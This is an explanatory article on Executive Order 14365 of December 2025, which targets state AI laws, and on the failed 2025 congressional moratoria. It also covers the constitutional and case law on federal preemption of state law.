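# Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws and its effect on state legislation

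## What the order says

On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). To counter state laws on artificial intelligence (AI) that his administration considers excessive, he instructed federal officials to sue states, name the laws the administration objects to, withhold grant money, interpret existing federal statutes as overriding state ones, and write a bill for Congress. The order itself suspends no state law, so companies still had to obey the state AI statutes already in force.

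Much of the first coverage wrongly reported that the order itself blocked state AI laws. In Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025), Mike Masnick collected headlines to that effect from the New York Times, CNN, CNBC, NBC and the Guardian, and replied that an executive order is a memo telling federal employees how to do their jobs. The law firm Mintz took the same view in *Federal Takeover of AI Governance?* (2025), telling businesses to keep complying with state requirements. According to IA Magazine's *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI*, an article for insurance agents, the order gives the Justice Department no new power and makes no state law easier to strike down.

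### Who makes law, and what preemption is

Congress passes federal statutes, and the president signs or vetoes them and sees that officials carry them out. Congress may legislate only on subjects that the Constitution gives it, and one of the broadest is commerce among the states. Federal agencies can write binding regulations only where a statute authorizes them to. Each of the 50 states has its own legislature and governor and makes law on most of everyday life, including contracts, insurance, injuries, policing and consumer fraud. When Trump signed the order, there was no federal standard for AI, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) noted, and states had been filling the gap.

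Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes two forms. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly states that it overrides state law, and implied when it overrides state law without stating so. One kind of implied preemption, conflict preemption, arises when a state law contradicts a federal law or obstructs its purpose. If a federal statute required chatbot makers to publish their test results and a state law forbade it, the state law would give way, since nobody could obey both. Both forms require a federal law, and a president's instructions to officials do not ordinarily count as one. Trump therefore had to work through agencies, courts and Congress, and lawyers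 dispute how far the agencies' existing powers reach.

### The complaints and the policy

In Section 1 of the order, Trump makes three complaints about state AI laws. He says that regulating state by state creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which is hardest on start-ups. He also says that state laws increasingly make companies "embed ideological bias" in their models, and that some apply beyond the state's borders and so interfere with interstate commerce.

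The order's complaints about state AI laws differ greatly in legal weight. A patchwork of state laws is not a defect in itself. Each state has its own insurance and divorce laws, and only Congress can decide that AI should be different. The complaint that states regulate beyond their borders matches a recognized constitutional claim, which the Justice Department can take to court. The complaint about bias rests on one example, a 2024 Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in how an automated system treats or affects protected groups. Trump writes that this law "may even force AI models to produce false results", but the order gives no example of a model that Colorado had forced to do so.

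Section 1 also acknowledges that the administration "must act with the Congress" to get a national standard. The order's remaining measures are meant to cover the time until one exists. Trump wants that standard to forbid conflicting state laws and to protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyrights and safeguard communities.

Section 2, a single sentence, makes it federal policy to keep and extend American "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". Almost everything after it depends on this policy, because state laws become targets by conflicting with it. The order doesn't define "minimally burdensome", "onerous" or "State AI law", so readers could disagree about whether a law that makes an AI developer file one form a year conflicts with the policy.

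### The levers

The table lists the tasks that sections 3 to 8 assign, as published in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official gazette. It also gives the deadlines, calculated from the date of signing.

| Section | Task | Responsible official | Deadline | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Set up the AI Litigation Task Force to sue states | Attorney General | 10 January 2026 | The order itself; lawsuits need no prior listing |
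| 4 | Publish a list of onerous state AI laws | Secretary of Commerce | 11 March 2026 | The order itself |
| 5(a) | Issue a notice barring listed states from some broadband money | Secretary of Commerce, through the Assistant Secretary for Communications and Information | 11 March 2026 | The order itself, but the bar applies only to states on the Commerce list |
| 5(b) | Review other discretionary grants for similar conditions | All departments and agencies | None | A state law that conflicts with the policy, listed or not |
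| 6 | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | Publication of the list |
| 7 | Issue a policy statement on deception and AI outputs | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 11 March 2026 | The order itself |
| 8 | Draft a preemption bill for Congress | Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, with the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology | None | The order itself |

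Mintz lists the first deadlines as 15 January and 16 March. Those dates are consistent with counting from 16 December, when the Federal Register published the order, but the order's deadlines run from "the date of this order".

The Task Force is a Justice Department unit whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the section 2 policy. Its lawyers may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful "in the Attorney General's judgment". That last phrase lets the attorney general choose freely whom to sue, but judges still decide the cases. Attorney General Pam Bondi created the unit on 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*.

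The most important step in the sequence is the Commerce Department's list, in which the secretary must identify onerous state laws and specify which should go to the Task Force. At a minimum, the list must include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel developers or deployers (the companies that put a model to use) to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. Courts have held that the First Amendment limits what a government can make a company say. To identify laws in the second category, Commerce must therefore make a constitutional judgment that normally comes from a court. The secretary may also list state laws that promote AI innovation, but states get no reward for having them.

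The most direct risk for a listed state is losing money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion federal grant program for high-speed internet. Section 5(a) covers only the non-deployment funds, about $21 billion left over once states have paid for their construction projects. States with listed laws are to lose eligibility for these funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", which leaves open how much they could lose. The Commerce notice must also describe how a fragmented set of state AI rules threatens the broadband program, so the order settles that finding before the department looks into it.

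Section 5(b) is vaguer and potentially much wider. Every federal agency must review its discretionary grants, where officials have some choice over who receives the money, and determine whether it may attach a condition to them. The condition would bar states from passing a conflicting AI law and require any state that already has one to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period. Agencies need not wait for the Commerce list, since the text covers any AI law that conflicts with the order's policy, not only those listed or challenged.

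The FCC, which regulates communications, and the FTC, which polices unfair business practices, have narrower jobs. The FCC's chairman has to open a proceeding on "whether to adopt" a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws, so the commission could finish the proceeding without adopting one. The FTC's chairman has to issue a statement explaining how Section 5, the part of the Federal Trade Commission Act that forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, applies to AI models. Trump wants the agency to reason that when a state law makes a company change a truthful output, the changed output deceives the user, so the state law must yield to the federal ban on deception. As with the broadband notice, the order sets the conclusion in advance, because the statement "must explain the circumstances" in which preemption occurs, not whether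 it occurs at all.

Only some of the order's measures depend on the Commerce list. Without it, the Justice Department can still sue, the FTC can still issue its statement, and the White House can still send a bill to Congress. But the broadband funding bar applies to no state, and the FCC's 90-day period does not begin. If Commerce had published the list on the last permitted day, the FCC would have had until 9 June 2026. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), however, only the Justice Department met its deadline among the agencies with tasks due by 11 March.

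Missing a deadline has no legal consequence, because of the general provisions in section 9, most of which are boilerplate found in nearly every executive order. Officials must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law" and within the money Congress has appropriated, so the order gives agencies no new power to withhold grants. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, so an AI company that wanted Colorado's law on the Commerce list could not use the order to make the secretary publish one.

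### What section 8 spares

The bill that section 8 calls for is to set up a uniform federal framework and preempt state AI laws that conflict with the policy. Section 8(b) then fences off some subjects. The recommendation "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws" on:

- child safety protections;
- AI compute and data center infrastructure, except for "generally applicable permitting reforms";
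- a state government's own procurement and use of AI;
- "other topics as shall be determined".

The exception in the second item still lets the White House propose general changes to building and environmental permits, even if they affect data centers. The last item allows more exemptions but does not specify the topics or who will choose them.

These exemptions apply only to the proposal to Congress. Sections 3, 4 and 5 contain none, so the Task Force may sue over a state's child-safety law for chatbots, Commerce may list the law as onerous, and the state may then lose broadband money. Casey Mock, a lecturer at Duke University, made this point a few days after the signing in an essay that appears on the National Education Policy Center's *Tomorrow's Mess* page. Mock had been talking to governors' offices and accused David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, of misleading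 Republican governors about it.

Sacks's remarks at the signing were broader than the order's text. *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes him telling Trump that the order was for use against "the most onerous and excessive state regulations" and that "kids safety, we're going to protect". This may have been a sincere statement of how the administration meant to use its discretion, but it was not binding, and on 26 March 2026 Sacks announced that he was leaving the post, as Bose reported for Reuters. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is more careful. It declares a commitment to children's "dignity, privacy, and safety" and points to the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law against deepfake exploitation, but promises no exemption from lawsuits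 or from the list. The Mintz lawyers wrote that states keep their authority "particularly in the carve-outs", which reads section 8 as if it covered the whole order.

### Who shaped it

Sacks, a partner at the venture firm Craft Ventures, championed the order inside the White House. Bloomberg Government attributed the order to months of lobbying by AI companies, led by OpenAI and Google, and by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Trump said he had consulted many technology executives and indicated that Apple's Tim Cook was one of them.

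A draft leaked on 19 November 2025 and caused an outcry. A Verge article, preserved by the Institute for Family Studies as *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws* (2025), described lawyers and policymakers reading the draft line by line and noticing how much power it would have given Sacks and how many agencies it excluded. Under the final text, Sacks, as Special Advisor, is consulted on every measure except the broadband notice and co-writes the bill. Mock thought this still let Sacks determine which laws the government attacks. The decisions formally belong to the attorney general, the Commerce secretary and the two chairmen, but consultation may be enough for an adviser with influence over the president to shape them.

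The contents also changed after the draft leaked. The exemptions in section 8 are new, as is the option of praising good state laws. The White House dropped a reference to SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models, and a claim that state legislatures had introduced over 1,000 AI bills. The fact sheet still used that figure, as did Sacks at the ceremony, where he added that more than 100 had passed. Hendrix calls the claim disputed. Most bills die, so the number introduced is a poor measure of what companies have to comply with.

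Trump signed the order in the Oval Office during an event that began at 6:05 p.m., according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025). Sacks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas stood around him. Lutnick's department had to write the list, and Cruz had led the push in Congress that summer to ban state AI laws. A photograph in Pluribus News' *Trump signs order to halt state AI regulations* (2025) shows Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, handing Trump the pen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also attended, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the technology investor Chamath Palihapitiya was at Trump's side.

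Trump said that AI companies needed "one source of approval or disapproval", according to States Newsroom's *Trump signs order intended to block states from regulating AI* (2025). But the order contains no federal license, review or approval for AI models.

Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reported that populists in Trump's own movement had pitched two rival drafts to the White House in the week of the signing, without success. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, texted Axios that Sacks had "face-planted twice" trying to get preemption through Congress and had now misled the president about it.

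## The failed moratorium in Congress

Congress twice declined to block state AI laws in 2025, before Trump tried to do so through federal agencies. Republican leaders first put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into that summer's budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In November they tried to attach a ban to the annual defense bill and failed again. As a federal law, either measure could have overridden state laws directly.

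### The ten-year ban in the House bill

Republican staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee published the first text of the moratorium on Sunday 11 May 2025, two days before the committee was due to take up the bill, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They put it in a section that would give the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with AI.

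Section 43201 of the budget bill that the House passed would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws. The bill defined automated decision systems broadly, to include any process derived from statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making", so software that ranks job applicants would have counted as well as chatbots.

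The exceptions were narrow. A state could enforce a law whose main purpose and effect was to remove obstacles to AI or speed up paperwork, as long as the law put no special duties or unreasonable fees on the technology. It could also enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty. Tech Policy Press reported that the House Rules Committee added this exemption shortly before the vote. Several states fine people who make deceptive AI-generated videos of candidates, or let the candidates sue. Those states would have lost these remedies, but a state that punished the same conduct with jail could still have enforced its law.

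The section set no federal AI standard to replace the state rules it would have suspended. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP.

### The Senate version and the broadband money

Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation. But the Byrd Rule bars these bills from including provisions that don't affect the budget, or that affect it only incidentally, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. A plain ban on state laws is hard to describe as a budget measure. The National Conference of State Legislatures, a bipartisan body, had already told the House that the ban broke the rule, IAPP reported.

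Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, turned the moratorium into a condition on federal money. His committee's text of 5 June offered states $500 million for AI infrastructure through BEAD, the federal broadband program, but only if they paused their AI regulations, according to Roll Call (2025). In principle, a state could turn down the money and keep its laws. Trump used the same method in section 5 of his December order, with different broadband funds.

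The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who advises on the chamber's rules, cleared the provision in a ruling announced on 21 June, as Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025) reported. She then reopened the question, and on 26 June senators told Axios that she wanted a rewrite (*Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review*, 2025). A day later she approved the measure on the understanding that its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to a Senate Democrats' announcement quoted in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

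Accounts differed on how much money a state would risk. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Cruz's original proposal covered the entire $42 billion program and that only the later revision was limited to $500 million, but Roll Call had found the smaller figure in the text of 5 June. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new money, while Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's top Democrat, said it could apply to all the program's money.

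Neenan (2025), in *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*, explained how Cruz and Cantwell could disagree about the risk to existing broadband grants while citing the same text. If a state accepted any of the new money and then broke the moratorium, the Commerce Department could take back its original grant too. Cruz's office answered that accepting the money was voluntary. Cantwell's office thought that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could make states accept it, because he had to approve their spending plans.

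### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise and the vote

Axios calculated that if every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, four Republican votes would be enough to pass the change. The Texas Tribune (2025) listed Rand Paul of Kentucky, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee among the moratorium's most ardent Republican opponents. Winning over one of them could have saved it, and Cruz negotiated with Blackburn.

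Blackburn and Cruz announced a deal on Sunday 29 June. It cut the moratorium to five years and listed kinds of state law that could stay in force, including laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which guards recording artists against AI imitations of their voices.

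But the exemption applied only to laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Within hours, Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out in *The AI Moratorium* that the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies. A court could easily find that burden disproportionate, and the exemption would then not protect the law it was written for. They also expected companies to be able to sue states directly, so even a sound state law might have spent years in court.

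The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was less concerned. In *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, it described the new wording as simply naming some types of generally applicable law that would be exempt. Arnold and Bullock are more convincing, because the earlier text exempted generally applicable laws regardless of how heavily they burdened AI.

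Blackburn withdrew from the deal on the evening of Monday 30 June, her office confirmed to Axios (2025). In a statement to MeriTalk, she called the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She joined Cantwell, Democrat Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Republican Susan Collins of Maine in offering an amendment to strike the whole provision. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if she had stayed, and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement", according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*.

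Senators started voting on the amendment at 4:09 a.m. on 1 July and adopted it at 4:24, by 99 to 1 (Senate Daily Press Gallery, 2025). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against. Shortly after noon the Senate passed the budget bill 51 to 50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version, which had no moratorium, on 3 July, and Trump signed it the next day, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington.

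Opposition to the ban was weaker than the lopsided vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to strike it after losing the deal he needed. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the ban, attributed the defeat to how drafters had to write it to fit the reconciliation rules, and warned against concluding that almost all senators reject preemption. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for it.

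### The case for one national rule

Supporters of the moratorium argue that a developer usually offers the same model across the country, so it must either satisfy the strictest state or maintain different versions. Much of the legal work is a fixed cost. A company of ten people has to read the same statutes as Google, with far less revenue to pay for it, which is why Trump singles out start-ups in the order. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported nearly 100 state AI laws and nearly 1,000 more proposals at the time of the Senate vote.

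There is also a democratic argument that if California's market is too big for companies to leave, its legislature in effect writes the rules for people in Ohio who cannot vote it out. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, argued that the federal government, not the states, should govern interstate commerce (Jackson, 2025, *‘Big Beautiful’ Bill Blocking US State-Based AI Regulations Passes House*). Whether such state laws are constitutional is a separate question, because a law can be bad policy without being unlawful.

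The third argument is competition with China. Supporters fear that American companies will lose time to compliance while Chinese rivals answer to one government.

The strength of the first argument depends on how much compliance costs. The White House called the state regime "costly" in its fact sheet, but Trump's order includes no dollar figure. The number of state laws is a poor measure of the cost, because a statute on deepfakes in election ads costs nothing to a start-up that sells accounting software, and filing the same form in two states costs little more than filing it in one. A useful estimate would have to add up the cost of the duties that apply to a particular company and work out how much of it comes from differences between states.

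Large companies also pushed for the moratorium. It was the top priority for major technology firms including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), which also named the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios as supporters. *US Senate removes controversial 'AI moratorium' from budget bill* (Bellan, 2025) added OpenAI's Sam Altman, Palmer Luckey of the defense company Anduril and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Their support means that start-ups were not the only ones who stood to gain, though it doesn't refute the argument about start-ups.

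### The case against

The most common objection was that Congress had nothing ready to replace the state laws. Forty attorneys general, including Republicans from Ohio, Tennessee, Arkansas, Utah and Virginia, wrote on 16 May that a broad moratorium "while Congress fails to act" was irresponsible (Insurance Journal, 2025). Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California who had written a bill on the safety of advanced models, called the proposal "truly gross" (Fortune, 2025).

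Opponents could also point out that states had acted faster than Congress. By May 2025, half the states had passed laws on AI deepfakes in political campaigns, most within the previous year, according to a tracker kept by the advocacy group Public Citizen and cited by Fortune. Blackburn told the Senate that states had legislated on deepfakes and online privacy while Congress had been unable to. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and a former Google employee of five years, said that a decade is "a lifetime in technology", Pluribus News reported.

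In the same online meeting, Dan Knodl, a Wisconsin Republican, described the states as laboratories whose work Congress could learn from. Other states can avoid Colorado's rules if they fail, but a mistake in a national statute affects everyone. Supporters of a single rule can fairly reply that an experiment is less attractive when companies and customers in other states bear part of the burden. This objection is stronger for rules on how developers build a model than for rules on how a local landlord or insurer uses one, and the House text covered both.

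Cantwell's staff tried to show how much the moratorium would sweep away. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* lists, among others:

- Utah and Maine laws requiring businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI;
- bans on rent-setting algorithms in Colorado, San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis;
- rights in 17 states' privacy laws to opt out of automated profiling;
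- old restrictions on automated telemarketing calls, including an Arkansas law of 1981.

The last item is unconvincing, since a machine can dial numbers and play a recording without using anything the House bill defined as AI. The first three are much harder to dismiss.

Many of the laws at risk came from Republican states, and their governors objected. On 27 June, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led a letter from 17 Republican governors. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) lists the others as the governors of Tennessee, Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, South Carolina, Oklahoma, Missouri, Iowa, Nebraska, North Dakota, South Dakota, Wyoming, Utah, Montana, Idaho and Alaska. The Republican governors (2025) praised the budget bill as a whole but wrote that the moratorium, a small part of it, threatened "to undo all the work states have done" against the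 misuse of AI. Associations of state and local governments had sent their own letter a day earlier, published by NASCIO (2025), the organization of state chief information officers.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that the compromise left child-safety laws exposed, and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety worried about its effect on state rules for self-driving cars. Both statements appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Parents whose children had died after online harms also lobbied senators.

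Not all of the moratorium's opponents opposed preemption itself. Blackburn wanted Congress to pass "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy law before it blocked state laws. A legislator who shared her view would reject a moratorium but might still vote for a federal statute that replaced state rules with adequate federal ones. A moratorium alone let Congress avoid the harder question of what those federal rules should require.

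### The defense bill

The second attempt used the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly bill that sets military policy. Members of Congress often attach unrelated measures to it because they treat it as a bill that has to pass. On 17 November 2025, House majority leader Steve Scalise told Punchbowl News that Republican leaders were looking to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Two days later, they had not released details of the ban.

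Trump endorsed the idea on social media on 18 November, asking for "one Federal Standard" in the defense bill or a separate bill. He wrote that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race." He also complained that states were trying to produce "Woke AI", citing a Black George Washington. He was referring to images that Google's Gemini had generated in 2024, which no state law had required.

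The opposition from the summer returned. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the measure a "poison pill". Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology told Quinlan that it had nothing to do with defense. On 25 November, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general urged Congress to reject any moratorium, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). The next day, members of the House sent leaders a similar letter, published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025). Congress had again failed to pass a moratorium by the time Trump signed the order, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025).

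### The leaked draft and the signed order

The White House had been preparing an executive order as an alternative. A draft leaked the day after Trump's post, and the news site Transformer published it in full. *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025) said officials might issue the order as early as 21 November. DLA Piper wrote that they had apparently paused it. Trump signed a revised version three weeks after the leak.

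| Subject | Draft of 19 November | Order of 11 December |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy" | "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" |
| Laws the Task Force is to challenge | State AI laws | State AI laws inconsistent with the section 2 policy |
| States that lose broadband money | Those with laws on the Commerce list | Those with onerous laws on the list |
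| Review of other grants | Agencies act alone | Agencies consult the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto |
| Promise not to enforce a law | For any year in which the state receives the grant | For the grant's performance period |
| Authors of the bill for Congress | Special Advisor and Director of the Office of Legislative Affairs | Special Advisor and Assistant to the President for Science and Technology |
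| Subjects the bill must spare | None | Child safety, data centers, state procurement and others |

The tone changed most. The drafters had blamed state laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning that some companies stoked fear of AI to obtain rules that would hurt competitors. They had also complained that the most restrictive states could "dictate national AI policy". The passages on working with Congress and on protecting children, copyrights and communities replaced both complaints.

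The enforcement provisions hardly changed. The deadlines stayed the same, and the instructions to the FCC and the FTC stayed almost word for word. The Task Force was limited to laws that conflict with the section 2 policy, but that policy is so vague that the limit excludes few laws. Adding "onerous" to the broadband clause was partly a clarification, because the Commerce Department could now list laws it favored as well as laws it opposed. Sacks, whose influence had drawn much of the criticism, even gained a role in the grant review.

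## Whether a president or an agency can override state law

The Supremacy Clause places the Constitution, the statutes Congress makes under it, and treaties above state law. It does not list executive orders, so an order can displace a state law only by carrying out one of those three. When Trump signed his order, Congress had passed no general AI statute for him to carry out.

Presidents can instruct federal officials by executive order, and an order can bind people outside the government if it uses a power that a statute gives the president directly. Harry Truman and George W. Bush both tried to go further and lost in the Supreme Court.

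### Truman's steel mills and Bush's memorandum

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger national defense, so a few hours before the strike was due, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued. Truman's lawyers cited no statute and argued that his constitutional powers, including command of the armed forces, together allowed the seizure.

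In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against President Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected an amendment that would have allowed such seizures in emergencies. Black called preventing labor disputes from halting production "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". He also observed that Truman's order read like a statute, since it gave reasons, proclaimed a policy and authorized an official to write rules for it. Trump's order has a similar structure, but it gives instructions only to federal officials, so *Youngstown* does not make it unlawful.

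Truman's seizure of private property involved no state law, but Bush did try to override state law. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken a treaty by failing to tell 51 Mexican nationals of their right to ask for their consulate's help. It said American courts had to review their convictions. In February 2005 Bush issued a memorandum declaring that state courts would give effect to the ruling. José Ernesto Medellín, whom Texas had sentenced to death for murder, asked the Texas courts for that review, and they refused because he had raised the issue too late under state law.

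Bush had a stronger starting point than Trump because he was trying to honor a treaty obligation. In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court called his aims "plainly compelling" but ruled for Texas, because the treaties were not domestic law on their own and Congress had not passed a statute to make them so. The Court wrote that the president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed "allows the President to execute the laws, not make them". Ted Cruz, then the solicitor general of Texas, argued the case for the state, and 18 years later he stood beside Trump at the signing of the AI order.

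In a footnote, the justices agreed that it was hard to believe a president acting under a ratified treaty could never set aside state law.

In *Medellín*, the Supreme Court used Justice Robert Jackson's framework from *Youngstown*. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's expressed or implied will. A direct presidential ban on state AI laws might well fall into the weakest category. The law firm Ropes & Gray suggests that Congress's two refusals to pass a moratorium in 2025 could mean it does not intend to stop states from regulating. But the moratorium failed for several reasons, and declining to block state laws is not the same as protecting them. A court could reasonably choose the uncertain category instead, though Trump would still need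 to find a source for the power in the Constitution.

### Express, field and conflict preemption

Even after Congress passes a statute, courts may have to decide how much state law it displaces. The simplest form is express preemption. The House moratorium of May 2025 would have been an example, because its text barred states from enforcing laws regulating AI models. Lawyers would then have argued about which state laws the text covered.

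In field preemption, Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves states no room for their own rules, even ones that agree with federal law. If Congress created an agency to license every large AI model, with detailed rules on testing, security and release, a court might conclude that California could not require a second license. That argument is not convincing today because Congress has passed almost no laws regulating AI.

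Conflict preemption can apply even when a company can comply with both laws. For example, a federal statute might let developers voluntarily share safety-test results with a government laboratory in confidence, while a state law requires them to publish the same results. A developer could obey both laws by publishing, but many would stop sharing their results with the laboratory. A court could strike down the state law for that reason.

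Ropes & Gray thinks this kind of obstruction is the administration's most likely theory. Its weakness is that a state law must obstruct the purpose of a valid federal law. Trump set the purpose of "global AI dominance" in an executive order, and Congress has not enacted it.

### When an agency can preempt

A federal regulation can displace state law just as a federal statute can, if the agency acts within the power Congress gave it. The leading case began in the early 1980s, when the FCC changed how telephone companies wrote off the cost of their equipment. Companies recover these write-offs from customers as an expense, so the change affected prices. States set the prices of calls within their borders, and many wanted to keep their own accounting methods. The FCC at first agreed that they could, but in 1983 it reversed itself and declared that the state methods would frustrate its policy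 of promoting competition.

In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. Federal Communications Commission et al* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the states because the Communications Act, which created the FCC, denied the agency jurisdiction over in-state service. The telephone companies warned that state regulators were endangering the industry's finances, but the justices said it was not their job to judge whether the FCC's policy was wise. Justice William Brennan wrote that "an agency may not confer power upon itself." A court reviewing a federal rule against state AI laws would therefore first ask which statute lets the agency regulate AI. Legal experts told Axios that the order directs agencies to take steps that could exceed their authority (*Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court*, 2025).

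*Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) is closer to Trump's aims, because the FCC was trying to stop states from regulating something it had just deregulated itself. In 2018 it repealed most of its net neutrality rules, which had required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. To do so, it classified broadband as an "information service", a category over which the Communications Act gives it much less power. It also barred states from passing stricter rules. According to Justia's summary of the case, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to throw out the whole order but struck down the ban on state rules. The FCC had not based the ban on any statutory authority, a failure the judges called "fatal" in a passage quoted by the digital-rights group EFF.

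By reclassifying broadband, the FCC had given up the power it would have needed to override state laws. This is awkward for an administration that wants both light federal regulation and no state regulation. Two other appeals courts have followed *Mozilla*. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, refused to block that state's net neutrality law, reasoning that "only the invocation of federal regulatory authority can preempt state regulatory authority" (decision available on FindLaw). The Second Circuit agreed in a case about broadband prices, as the Federalist Society's *Second Circuit Rejects Preemption Challenge to New York's Broadband Rate Regulation* explains.

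Some precedent also supports the administration. The Federalist Society's *The Preemption Predicament Over Broadband Internet Access Services* cites two Eighth Circuit decisions, from 2007 and 2018, which held that state regulation of an information service conflicted with a "federal policy of nonregulation". But the court was interpreting the Communications Act, in which Congress had created the category of information services. Congress has passed no comparable AI statute from which a court could infer that it wanted the technology left unregulated.

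### The argument from foreign policy

The best precedent for the administration is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), in which a president's foreign policy displaced a state law without an act of Congress. Many European Jews had bought life insurance before or during the Second World War, and insurers never paid them or their heirs. In 1999 California ordered every insurer doing business in the state to disclose all policies that it or a related company had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. An insurer that refused would lose its license.

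President Bill Clinton preferred to negotiate, and in July 2000 he and the German chancellor signed an agreement for a fund of 10 billion marks to compensate victims of German companies. In return, the companies wanted protection from American lawsuits. A voluntary international commission was to handle the insurance claims. Clinton's officials had warned California that its law could derail the deal, but the state insurance commissioner insisted on enforcing it.

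The Supreme Court ruled for the insurers by five votes to four. Although the agreement contained no clause overriding state law, Justice David Souter wrote in the opinion (reproduced by FindLaw) that California's law clearly conflicted with the president's diplomacy and had to give way. He wrote that California was using "an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves". Congress had repeatedly failed to pass bills resembling California's law, and Souter did not treat its silence on Clinton's policy as disapproval.

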